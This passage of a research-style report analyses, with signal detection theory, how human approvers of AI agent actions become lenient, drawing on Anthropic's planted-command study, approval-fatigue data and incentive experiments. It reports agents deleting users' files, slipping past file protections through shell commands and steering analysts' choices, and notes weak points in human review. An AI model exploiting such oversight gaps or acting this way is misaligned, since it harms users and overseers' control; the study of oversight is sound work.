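3. The person receives a payoff and compares it with what they have come to expect.
4. A better payoff than expected adds to the weight of the cutoff they used, and a little to its neighbours. A worse one reduces it. Older results gradually count for less.

The person in this model never estimates how common harm is. They just repeat what has worked, which psychologists call the law of effect.

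Two cutoffs from the earlier worked example, in which 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful, show in simplified form how this affects an approver. The strict cutoff, which is the socially best threshold, catches 91% of harmful actions, and the lenient one catches 44%. Suppose the overseer gains 1 unit for each approval because work continues, gains nothing for a block, and loses 100 units for each harm that someone traces to them. The table shows the overseer's total payoff over 1,000 actions at each cutoff.

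| Cutoff | No harm traced | One harm in ten traced | Every harm traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 727 | 709 | 552 |
| Lenient | 975 | 864 | −137 |

The strict cutoff is much better for an overseer who hears about every harm. If they hear about only one in ten, the lenient cutoff is better for them, even though they lose the full 100 units each time.

If both cutoffs start with a weight of 10 and no harm comes to light, the chance of using the lenient one rises from 50% to about 62% after 100 actions and 71% after 500. A traced harm after 500 actions would reduce that chance only to about 63%, because the lenient cutoff has built up so much weight. The same harm at the 50th action would have stopped the overseer from using the lenient cutoff at all. In Erev's full model, forgetting gives a late correction a larger effect, but also makes that effect fade over time.

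Overseers are likely to learn late that they approved something harmful. If 2% of actions are harmful and the employer traces one harm in ten, someone who approves everything hears about a mistake once in 500 approvals on average. The chance of hearing nothing is 82% in the first 100 approvals and 37% in the first 500. Meanwhile, an overseer with the socially best threshold needlessly blocks about 25 of every 100 actions and notices each delay at once. Even a correct block may feel like just another delay unless someone finds out that the command was harmful.

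The share of harms that someone traces, t, therefore has the same effect on the average payoff as the overseer's share of the cost:

β_learned = β_social × s_F/(t × s_M)

An overseer might bear both costs in full but hear of only a tenth of the harms. If they learned to maximise their average payoff, their β would rise from 0.49 to 4.9. They would then catch 58% of harmful actions, and the total cost to everyone would rise from 430 to about 870. If they also bore only a twentieth of each traced harm, their β would be 98 and they would catch about 10% of harmful actions, which is close to approving everything.

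### When harm is rare

Rarity can make people miss things even when they lose nothing by raising an alarm. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that first drew attention to this in visual search. In a task that imitated baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that trained radiologists and security officers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

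Older research on vigilance found something similar with signals that appeared only briefly. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A command at an approval gate also stays on the screen, so visual search is a closer comparison than vigilance.

Some of the shift follows from the formula. If both errors are equally bad, β should rise from 1 to 99 when the share of displays containing a target falls from 50% to 1%. If sensitivity stayed the same in Wolfe's experiment, the rise in misses means the threshold moved by about 0.95 standard deviations, whereas under the formula it should move by about 1.5 for a searcher with a d′ of 3. People who only wanted to be right as often as possible may therefore have shifted too little. The shift is a problem in real screening because missing a bomb is much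 worse than opening a harmless bag.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether rarity changes the threshold or sensitivity. They found a large shift in the threshold (g = −1.80, measured against the variation between participants) and no reliable change in sensitivity (g = 0.13). The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

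They also found that the threshold shifted more when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing. Summary feedback after each block of trials made no clear difference, but all the evidence on it came from one publication.

Without feedback, the shift can disappear or reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people looking for road hazards or cancerous blood cells became reluctant to report rare targets only if they received feedback. In some categorization tasks, people start to include more doubtful cases as clear ones become rare. An overseer who never learned the result of a decision might therefore become stricter over time. Real overseers do get feedback, but mostly about delays, which participants in these experiments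 did not face when they reported a target.

#### Wandering minds

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that people mainly miss rare targets because their threshold shifts. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity in most of the analyses.

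That evidence is weaker than it sounds. On displays with a target, the model that included mind wandering but not rarity predicted people's answers about as well as the models that included both. The experimenters also observed mind wandering but did not cause it. They gave no feedback either, and other experiments suggest that its absence would have kept any shift in the threshold small.

Mind wandering can also look like a change in threshold. Suppose an attentive searcher finds 93% of targets and raises false alarms on 3% of displays without a target. If their mind wanders on a quarter of displays and they answer "no target" on all of those, they find only 70% of targets. Their measured threshold moves by about half a standard deviation, but their d′ also falls, from 3.4 to 2.5. Caruso and colleagues found no such fall on average across the studies they pooled, so mind wandering of this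 kind is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look directly at fewer objects before giving up. Wolfe's account has two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before reporting a target and one for how long they search before answering "no". At an approval gate, the second threshold corresponds to how much of a command the overseer reads before approving it.

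#### Raising the value of a rare catch

Money can offset some of the effect. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied how often targets appeared and what people gained or lost by finding or missing them. People were more likely to miss rarer targets, but rewards for correct answers and penalties for misses made this less likely. Navalpakkam and colleagues conclude that people chose optimally given how they perceived the rewards, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that people make only about a third of the best adjustment. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), larger rewards for rare targets also helped people find them, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

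People may also become stricter because of what they believe about their own record. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training examine 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms. Its threshold had changed without a significant change in sensitivity. In another experiment, people given bad news about both kinds of error raised more false alarms and missed just as many cancers. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce misses, even though no patient depended on the participants' answers.

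### Two people checking the same action

When an employer adds a second overseer to make up for a lenient one, each has less reason to block a harmful action because the other can catch it. *Toward a generalization of signal detection theory to n-person games* (Erev, Gopher and colleagues, 1995) analyses this as a "safety game", in which two people watch for the same danger and an accident happens only if both miss it.

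For either player, a miss matters only if the partner misses too. If the partner's hit rate is H_partner, then

β = [(1 − p)/p] × C_F/[C_M × (1 − H_partner)]

A player with a better partner needs more evidence before raising the alarm. In equilibrium, each player's threshold is the best reply to the other's.

Suppose two people with a d′ of 2 watch the actions in the worked example, and their errors are independent. Each loses 100 units if there is an accident, and a person who raises a false alarm loses 1 unit. One person alone would miss 9% of the harmful actions. In equilibrium, each of the two misses 25%, and together they miss about 6%. If both kept the threshold they would use alone, together they would miss less than 1%.

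Erev and colleagues also predicted that the less sensitive person would relax more. If one player has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and the other has a d′ of 1, the better player's hit rate falls only from 91% to 90%, while the weaker player's falls from 89% to 14%. The weaker player raises so many false alarms that they are usually better off leaving the job to their partner.

In a test of the theory, 28 pairs of people classified letters. As predicted, people reported fewer critical signals when they shared responsibility for detecting them, and the size of the shift depended on their sensitivity. This can happen without anyone working out the equilibrium. A simple model in which people repeat choices that turned out well reproduced the results, because a player whose partner prevents the accident finds that missing a signal did no harm.

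In two further experiments from *The effect of shared responsibility and competition in perceptual games* (Gopher, Itkin-Webman and colleagues, 2000), pairs of participants ran a simulated factory under different payoff rules, trying to produce as much as possible while avoiding costly accidents. They adjusted to the payoffs slowly, as a reinforcement-learning model of cutoffs predicts. Explaining the game in advance changed how they started but not the overall pattern. This suggests that briefing overseers on the consequences of errors may give them a better starting threshold without stopping it from drifting.

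In the equilibrium above, two checkers still miss slightly fewer harmful actions than one. Reviews differ on how much a second searcher helps with rare targets. Kunar and colleagues, citing Wolfe among others, say that having two people search the same display reduced the effect of rarity. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists pairing searchers among several remedies that Wolfe tried without success, and says that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped.

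### When the other checker is a machine

An automated check is not exposed to personal risk, and its designers set its threshold. It doesn't become less strict because a person is also watching. The person can still become less strict because of the check, but that may be the right response. If a check stops 90% of the harmful actions in the worked example before they reach the overseer, only 2 remain, and the socially best β rises to about 5, as it would with a safer agent.

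This is only right if the overseer knows how good the check is. An overseer who believed it stopped 99% of harmful actions would use a β of 49 and catch 17% of those that got through, instead of 58%. The calculation also assumes that these actions look as dangerous as the ones the check stopped. They may well look less dangerous, which would also lower the overseer's sensitivity.

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer have studied how much a person contributes to a decision shared with a machine. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* distinguishes role responsibility, the duties that someone assigns to the operator, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual influence on the outcome. The model measures causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know what the machine did:

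Responsibility = H(outcome | machine)/H(outcome)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, not the hit rate. Suppose a machine recommends blocking half of all actions. An overseer who always follows it has 0% responsibility. An overseer who overrules it on a random 10% of actions of each kind has about 47%, and one who ignores it and tosses a coin has 100%. The measure therefore shows how much influence a person has but not whether they use it well.

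*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model with the behaviour of people who classified items with a machine's help. Both the influence people had and the responsibility they felt followed the model's predictions closely. The main exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better machine. If people generally feel less responsible as the machine improves, making them formally answerable for every approval may not make them feel that their decision matters.

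Blaming overseers might also be unfair. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) develops three measures of human responsibility for past outcomes, two of which apply to a single event. An investigator could use these to assess how much an overseer contributed to an accident before deciding on a penalty.

### Which drifts a personal stake would correct

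A larger stake can correct much of the leniency that comes from sharing responsibility. In the safety game, each player bears their own loss from an accident but ignores their partner's. Doubling each player's loss would make them take both players' losses into account. Each would then catch 81% of harmful actions, and together they would miss under 4%. The total loss, counted without the doubling, would fall from about 430 units to 400. Penalising each player for every miss, even when the partner prevented the accident, would return both to the threshold they use alone, and the extra false alarms would raise the total to about 540.

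A personal stake should also help people catch harmful actions that they would otherwise miss because such actions are rare, but the search experiments suggest that rarity would still cause some misses. It is less clear whether a stake would stop people's minds from wandering, since Dewis and colleagues did not vary what participants stood to lose.

Leniency is harder to correct when an overseer has learned it from delays. If the employer traces one harm in ten, making the penalty ten times as large restores the right average payoff, but the overseer still hears about a mistake only once in 500 approvals. In four experiments on rule-breaking with 816 participants, frequent inspections with small fines worked better than rare inspections with large fines, even though the expected fine was the same.

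If the employer never traces harm, t is zero and the size of the penalty doesn't affect what the overseer learns. Announcing a severe penalty might make the overseer stricter at first, but they would learn that the threat is empty as their harmful approvals went unpunished. For the penalty to have a lasting effect, the employer would first have to make harmful approvals visible, for example by planting test cases.

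## What people who approve AI agents' actions do

Planted test cases also let a company measure how many harmful actions people catch. Anthropic planted them on a large scale before it changed Claude Code's default. The results are some of the most direct evidence of what people do when asked to approve an agent's actions, although nobody in the study had anything to lose from a wrong approval.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

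The testers did coding work with Claude Code in the test environment described earlier. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did no worse in longer sessions.

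The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. So testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. Commands that get past an automated check seem to be harder for people to catch too. Someone who reviews only those commands may catch a smaller share than if they reviewed every command, even if they look just as carefully.

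The decline over a session is less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when to show the command. If the timing depended on how many prompts a tester got through, the late group may have included more people who approved quickly from the start.

Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the agent can work safely with fewer interruptions. Its announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check, which matters because a check that blocked every command would also have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside evaluation, cites a false-alarm rate of 0.4% from earlier Anthropic figures but found a higher miss rate than the 17% the company had reported. If the 0.4% also applied to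 the August study, the check's d′ would be nearly 4.

The programmer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it stops attackers who hide instructions in content the agent reads. He doubted that any version of the check could prevent data theft if a software package's instructions told the agent to fetch model files with a command that actually stole data. A person would probably approve that command too, because nothing in its text looks wrong.

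### Why the study can't show the effect of exposure

Anthropic didn't compare the testers with people who had a stake, so it's unclear whether having none is why they caught so little. People who risked losing money or their own files might have blocked most of the dangerous commands, or the same 13.6%.

The testers had other reasons to approve. A command that deletes everything in a test environment destroys nothing of value, so a tester who noticed it could reasonably have let it through. Others may have thought their job was to finish the coding task and that blocking a command would only slow them down. But being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than they would have been at home. People with a stake might therefore catch more or less than 13.6%.

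### Did the testers stop reading?

Without a false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether the testers were lenient or not looking. Anthropic's production data offer a rough substitute. Users refuse 3% of permission prompts, and nearly all prompts are presumably harmless. The first three rows of the table assume the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate. The last row assumes this rate had fallen to 0.5% by late in the session.

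| Part of the study | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked (assumed) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 13.6% | 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Early in a session | 17% | 3% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| After 50 prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| After 50 prompts, fewer refusals overall | 5% | 0.5% | 0.9 | 2.1 |

If testers still refused 3% of harmless prompts late in a session, they could hardly tell harmless commands from harmful ones, which would suggest that most had stopped reading. If they refused only 0.5%, they could tell the two apart as well as before and had just become more lenient. A rate in between would mean that both explanations were partly true. The published figures fit either explanation, but Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often testers refused harmless prompts early and late in a session, if the vendor kept those records.

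The assumed rate also affects the study's overall results. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts and refused 7%. If testers refused harmless commands at that 7% rate, their overall d′ was only about 0.4, and late in a session they refused dangerous commands less often than harmless ones.

An average d′ of 0.8 could also come from two groups of testers. Suppose some testers read the prompt and always recognised the danger, while the rest refused 3% of prompts at random without reading them. To produce the observed results, about 11% of testers would have to have read the dangerous prompt, falling from about 14% early in a session to 2% after 50 prompts. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the data can't show whether everyone was slightly attentive or a few people were very attentive.

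Making these testers stricter would not have helped much. With a d′ of 0.8, they would have had to refuse about 22% of harmless prompts to catch half of the dangerous ones. With the late-session d′ of 0.2, they would have had to refuse about 40%. To help much, a personal stake would have to make people read the commands as well as block more of them, unless the decline was mostly a change in threshold.

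### People working on their own projects

Real users usually have more to lose than the testers did, but they still approve almost everything. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Refusals fell from 7% in the company's March figures to 3% in its August figures. The drop could be a sign of growing fatigue, but it could also mean that the agent had become better at avoiding harmful commands.

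*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe. The agent can produce text faster than anyone can follow, and the user needs to remember what it has already done to understand what it proposes next. The paper argues that long use of automation also weakens the skills people need to oversee it. If so, a user who cares a great deal about the outcome could still become a worse reviewer. This is a position paper, though, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

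Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. A bad plan affects them directly, because they will get the wrong result or have to wait while the agent redoes the work. This fits the idea that exposure makes people look more carefully. But plans are also less frequent than permission prompts and usually easier to read. Rejecting one may just mean asking for a change, so the 39% doesn't measure how well users detect danger.

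Reading an agent's plan may give users a reason not to read its commands. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Someone who has approved a plan to tidy up a project may assume that it covers a later request to delete files, and not check which files the agent chose.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which is almost the same as allowing any command. 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 97% approval rate excludes the commands that these settings let through.

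Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and under the automated check, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check.

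These percentages don't show how often harm occurred in either mode. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and 12 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 automated ones, including all 12 harmful ones in each mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, so those who chose the automated check may have worked on different projects or given the agent different tasks. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use it.

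The comparison shows that people sometimes approve seriously harmful actions in their real work, but not who bore the harm. Some of the damaged databases may have belonged to the person who approved the action, though others probably belonged to an employer or a client.

### When agents damage users' files

Public complaints about agents show more clearly what some users lost. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing file access, posted between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm. The others described demonstrated attacks, or weaknesses that had not yet caused known damage.

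Agents wiped entire drives, erased home directories and deleted personal documents. Of the cases where it was clear from the reports whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% involved at least some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Most users whose reaction was known noticed the damage at once, but about 10% found out later, and in 8% of cases the affected user remained unaware.

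The user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent could act without asking because the user had approved actions in advance, often by turning on what developers call "YOLO mode". In one case, a user turned off delete protection in the coding tool Cursor so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. These users were often risking their own work, so having a lot to lose doesn't guarantee that someone will keep reviewing an agent's actions.

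Switching off the prompts can still be reasonable. Suppose one command in 10,000 would destroy eight hours of work, and careful reading would always catch it. Reading each prompt is then worth about three seconds. If the same command would destroy 160 hours of work, reading is worth almost a minute. A developer with good backups may therefore have little reason to read every prompt, while one without has a strong reason. But users have to estimate both the risk and the possible loss, and someone who has never had an accident may underestimate both.

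The prompts were a problem in 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval. A prompt shows the command but often not what it will do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file. A user with more at stake might be more likely to open the file or refuse the command, but still couldn't tell from the prompt alone that the code steals a password.

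We can't use the reports to estimate how much riskier it is to switch off the prompts, because users who did so and lost nothing had no reason to complain. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that start with permission checks off. But the two figures cover different products and periods, so their similarity doesn't show that prompts are useless. In most of the 290 reports, the user's review was not among the causes. For example, agents often got around file protections by using shell commands, or ran commands that an automatic filter had wrongly treated as safe.

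### Disagreement about what is harmful

The swapped command in Anthropic's study was clearly dangerous, but many real commands are harder to classify. Installing a new package or deploying code to a test server may be fine on one project and reckless on another.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, measured how often three reviewers agreed on whether 125 possible agent actions were safe, needed approval or should be blocked. Many of the actions were chosen because they were ambiguous or disguised. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' κ ("kappa") of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

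The reviewers, however, were a language model playing cautious, pragmatic and compliance-minded characters, not people. Judging the same actions, the pragmatic character called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45, which looks more like a difference in threshold than in sensitivity. Turan gave the characters different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was built in. We don't know whether human reviewers would agree more or less than the characters did.

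Turan also simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for a set number of reviews, then the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When fatigue began after 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through, because the reviewer stayed alert for longer. These results depend on the assumed fatigue curve, and Turan calls for a study with real people. Anthropic's testers caught 17% early in their sessions, which is below the simulation's minimum.

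### Experts who follow the agent's lead

Reading carefully may not be enough if the agent influences how the overseer sees the decision. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They asked 50 analysts to use Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend either expanding the programme or ending it.

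Along the way, the analysts made four choices, each between two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, and the analysts didn't know it had an assigned preference. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if it had no influence.

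According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent could therefore influence the result a lot before the final approval.

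Following the agent may have been reasonable. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. The analysts without an agent were not part of the randomised trial, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, someone who has seen an agent do good work has a reason to trust it when a decision is close.

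The study has other limits. The researchers told the agent to take a side, and they registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not the subject. Agents can have consistent preferences without being told to take a side, though, since an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs in a separate check.

Both options in this study were reasonable, so there was no harmful action to miss, and we can't calculate a d′ or a threshold. The cooperative was also fictional, so the analysts had no stake in whether its programme worked. We can therefore learn from the study how readily experts defer, but not whether they would defer less if they had something to lose from a bad recommendation.

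Researchers shouldn't rely on what overseers say about how careful they are. In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The paper concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A reviewer who says that a personal stake made them more careful could be wrong in the same way.

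### An experiment on who pays

None of these studies randomly assigned people to bear different shares of the loss. An experiment could do this by giving everyone the same prompts and changing only who pays for mistakes. Each participant would have a partner, and both would start with a bonus. Approving a dangerous command would cost the pair a large sum, and refusing a harmless one a small sum. The experimenters would randomly decide how much of each loss to take from the participant's bonus and take the rest from the partner's.

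The table shows five possible groups and what the earlier calculations predict for participants who care only about their own money.

| Group | Participant's share of the harm | Participant's share of the delay | Predicted threshold | Reason to read carefully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0% | 0% | No prediction | None |
| Small stake in both | 5% | 5% | Best for everyone | Weak |
| Full stake in both | 100% | 100% | Best for everyone | Strong |
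| Mostly delay | 5% | 100% | Too lenient | Weak |
| Mostly harm | 100% | 10% | Too strict | Weak |

Comparing a small stake in both errors with a full one would show whether a larger stake makes people read more carefully. If it does, their d′ should rise while their β stays the same. Comparing the full stake with "mostly delay" would show how people respond when they lose less from approving harm but just as much from blocking harmless commands. If participants with no stake did as well as those with a full one, concern for the partner or pride in the work would be a likely explanation.

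The experimenters would need to record refusals of both harmless and dangerous prompts, and how long each prompt stayed open. They should also place the dangerous commands at random points in the session. If participants learned the results only at the end, seeing which decisions had cost them money could not explain any difference between the groups. A second version could reveal each result immediately to test whether the difference grows as participants learn.

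Such an experiment wouldn't have to be much larger than Anthropic's. If Anthropic had divided its 1,053 testers into two equal groups and given one group a stake, the study would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 13.6% to 20% in the share of dangerous commands blocked. An experiment with five groups would need more people, or several dangerous commands per person. Using several commands would also help to show whether a few careful readers or many slightly attentive ones were doing the blocking, but participants might become suspicious if the commands appeared too often.

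A small bonus can't reproduce the stakes of losing a year's work or a job. An employer could create more realistic stakes by running the experiment with its own reviewers and randomly choosing whose mistakes would count in their performance reviews. It could use Anthropic's method of changing only the text of a prompt, so that no dangerous command would run even if a reviewer approved it.

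## What rewards, penalties and accountability do to overseers

Several experiments have varied what people stand to gain or lose when they review an AI system's suggestions. The participants classified images, checked facts or diagnosed patients rather than approving an agent's actions. Most of the experiments also rewarded people for being right, whichever kind of error they avoided, so they are better tests of whether stakes make people check more carefully than of whether stakes change people's threshold for accepting a suggestion.

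### Paying people to use their own judgement

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start with a model of someone who can either accept an AI system's answer or work out their own, which takes effort. The person does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_self − effort/(reward + penalty)

where P_AI and P_self are the chances that the AI and the person are right, the reward is what a right answer earns, and the penalty is what a wrong answer loses. Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one loses nothing, and the effort feels as bad as losing 1p. The last term is then about 0.17, so it pays to accept the AI's answer even if the person would be right 15 percentage points more often. If a right answer earned 60p, it would pay only if the gap were under 2 points. As with the value of reviewing, small stakes make it sensible not to look.

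Holstein and colleagues tested whether a bonus for independent work would change this. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or chose their own from 16 options. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. The second earned 3p, plus a fixed bonus of 3p if they chose to solve the image themselves. The third earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p for solving images on which the AI had low confidence. Each participant could earn at most £1.80.

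| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images finished in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI's label accepted, where the AI usually does better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| AI's label accepted, where people usually do better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Correct answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers, where people usually do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

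Both bonuses made people accept the AI's label less often, even when accepting it would have been wise. We can treat this as a detection problem in which the signal is an image that people usually judge better than the AI, and "yes" means solving it oneself. The acceptance rates then give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 without a bonus, 0.5 with the fixed bonus and 1.2 with the targeted one, so neither bonus made people better at telling when to solve an image themselves. The threshold (c) fell from −0.1 without a bonus to −0.8 with the fixed one and −0.5 with the targeted one, which means both bonuses made people readier to solve images themselves.

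The gains in accuracy are much less certain than the paper's tests imply. The paper reports a t of 5.04 for the targeted bonus's effect on overall accuracy, but the effect was only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an effect that small should give a t of about 0.5, which could easily be due to chance. The seven-point improvement on images where people usually do better would give a t of about 1.4, which could also be due to chance. The drop in acceptance is too large for this problem to explain.

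The targeted bonus also slowed participants down. They reported a higher mental load and finished about two fewer images than the group without a bonus. Multiplying images finished by accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with the fixed bonus. An employer who cared about the number of correct decisions per hour would have done worse with the targeted bonus, though one who cared mainly about the hardest cases might still prefer it.

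Some people took the bonus by choosing to solve the image and then entering the label the AI had just shown them. When people in the fixed-bonus group chose to solve, their answers matched the AI's label 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus and 32% with the targeted one. Not all of these matches were copied, because someone who honestly solves an easy image will often agree with the AI. But several participants admitted that they had chosen to solve images just to get the extra money.

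### Paying for accuracy

A bonus for correct decisions avoids this problem because people earn it however they reach those decisions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried one with online raters who checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Raters who got at least 80% right over six or more sentences doubled their hourly pay. The researchers compared accuracy on 280 sentences that were difficult for an AI fact-checker.

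Raters working unaided by the fact-checker were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.30). On the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus (p = 0.049). The overall figures imply that it fell by about a point on the other sentences. These raters had not seen the fact-checker's answers, so the gain cannot have come from relying on them less. The sentences it got wrong were also harder for people, and the bonus may have made raters persist with them. The evidence for this is thin, because the result is barely significant and was one of several comparisons.

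The bonus did not stop raters from following the fact-checker's mistakes. With or without the bonus, raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences it had got wrong. This result conflicts with an earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Jain and colleagues cite as evidence that larger rewards reduce over-reliance.

Raters who could earn the bonus spent longer on each sentence, so the bonus seems to have increased their effort. We don't know whether it changed their threshold, because the researchers split the results by whether the fact-checker was right, not by whether the sentence was accurate. The bonus may also have seemed too hard to earn. Someone who is right 70% of the time and rates 36 sentences, about the average number, has only an 11% chance of getting at least 80% of them right.

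Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger test with 2,784 people. Participants saw tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. They told half of the participants that the most accurate 10% would receive 75p on top of their £1.95 payment.

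The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, on how many wrong figures people accepted (misses), or on how many correct figures they rejected (false alarms), so neither their threshold nor their sensitivity seems to have changed. The bonus may have been too small, as it was worth only 7.5p to the average participant. Beck and colleagues also think people may already have been doing their best, since participants spent longer on each table than expected and some wrote to say they found the work interesting.

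Some participants who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, while others only had to say that it was wrong. The first group rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. This small amount of extra work had a clearer effect on the threshold for rejecting a figure than the chance of a bonus did. Requiring overseers to write a reason each time they block an AI action would probably make them more lenient in the same way.

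All of these participants were online workers with no stake in the subject. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) proposes this as a major reason so many experiments find automation bias. Among the studies it reviewed, nine found the bias and four didn't. The four that didn't each tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. But experts also know more about the task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of caring about the result from the effect of being able to judge it.

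### Why a bonus for accuracy can do so little

A bonus for accuracy rewards hits and correct rejections equally. If an overseer earns b for each correct decision on top of the costs they already bear, each error loses them an extra b, and the formula for their threshold becomes

β_private = [(1 − p)/p] × (s_F × C_F + b)/(s_M × C_M + b)

If someone already thinks the two errors are equally bad, the ratio stays at 1, so the bonus should make them look more carefully without changing their threshold.

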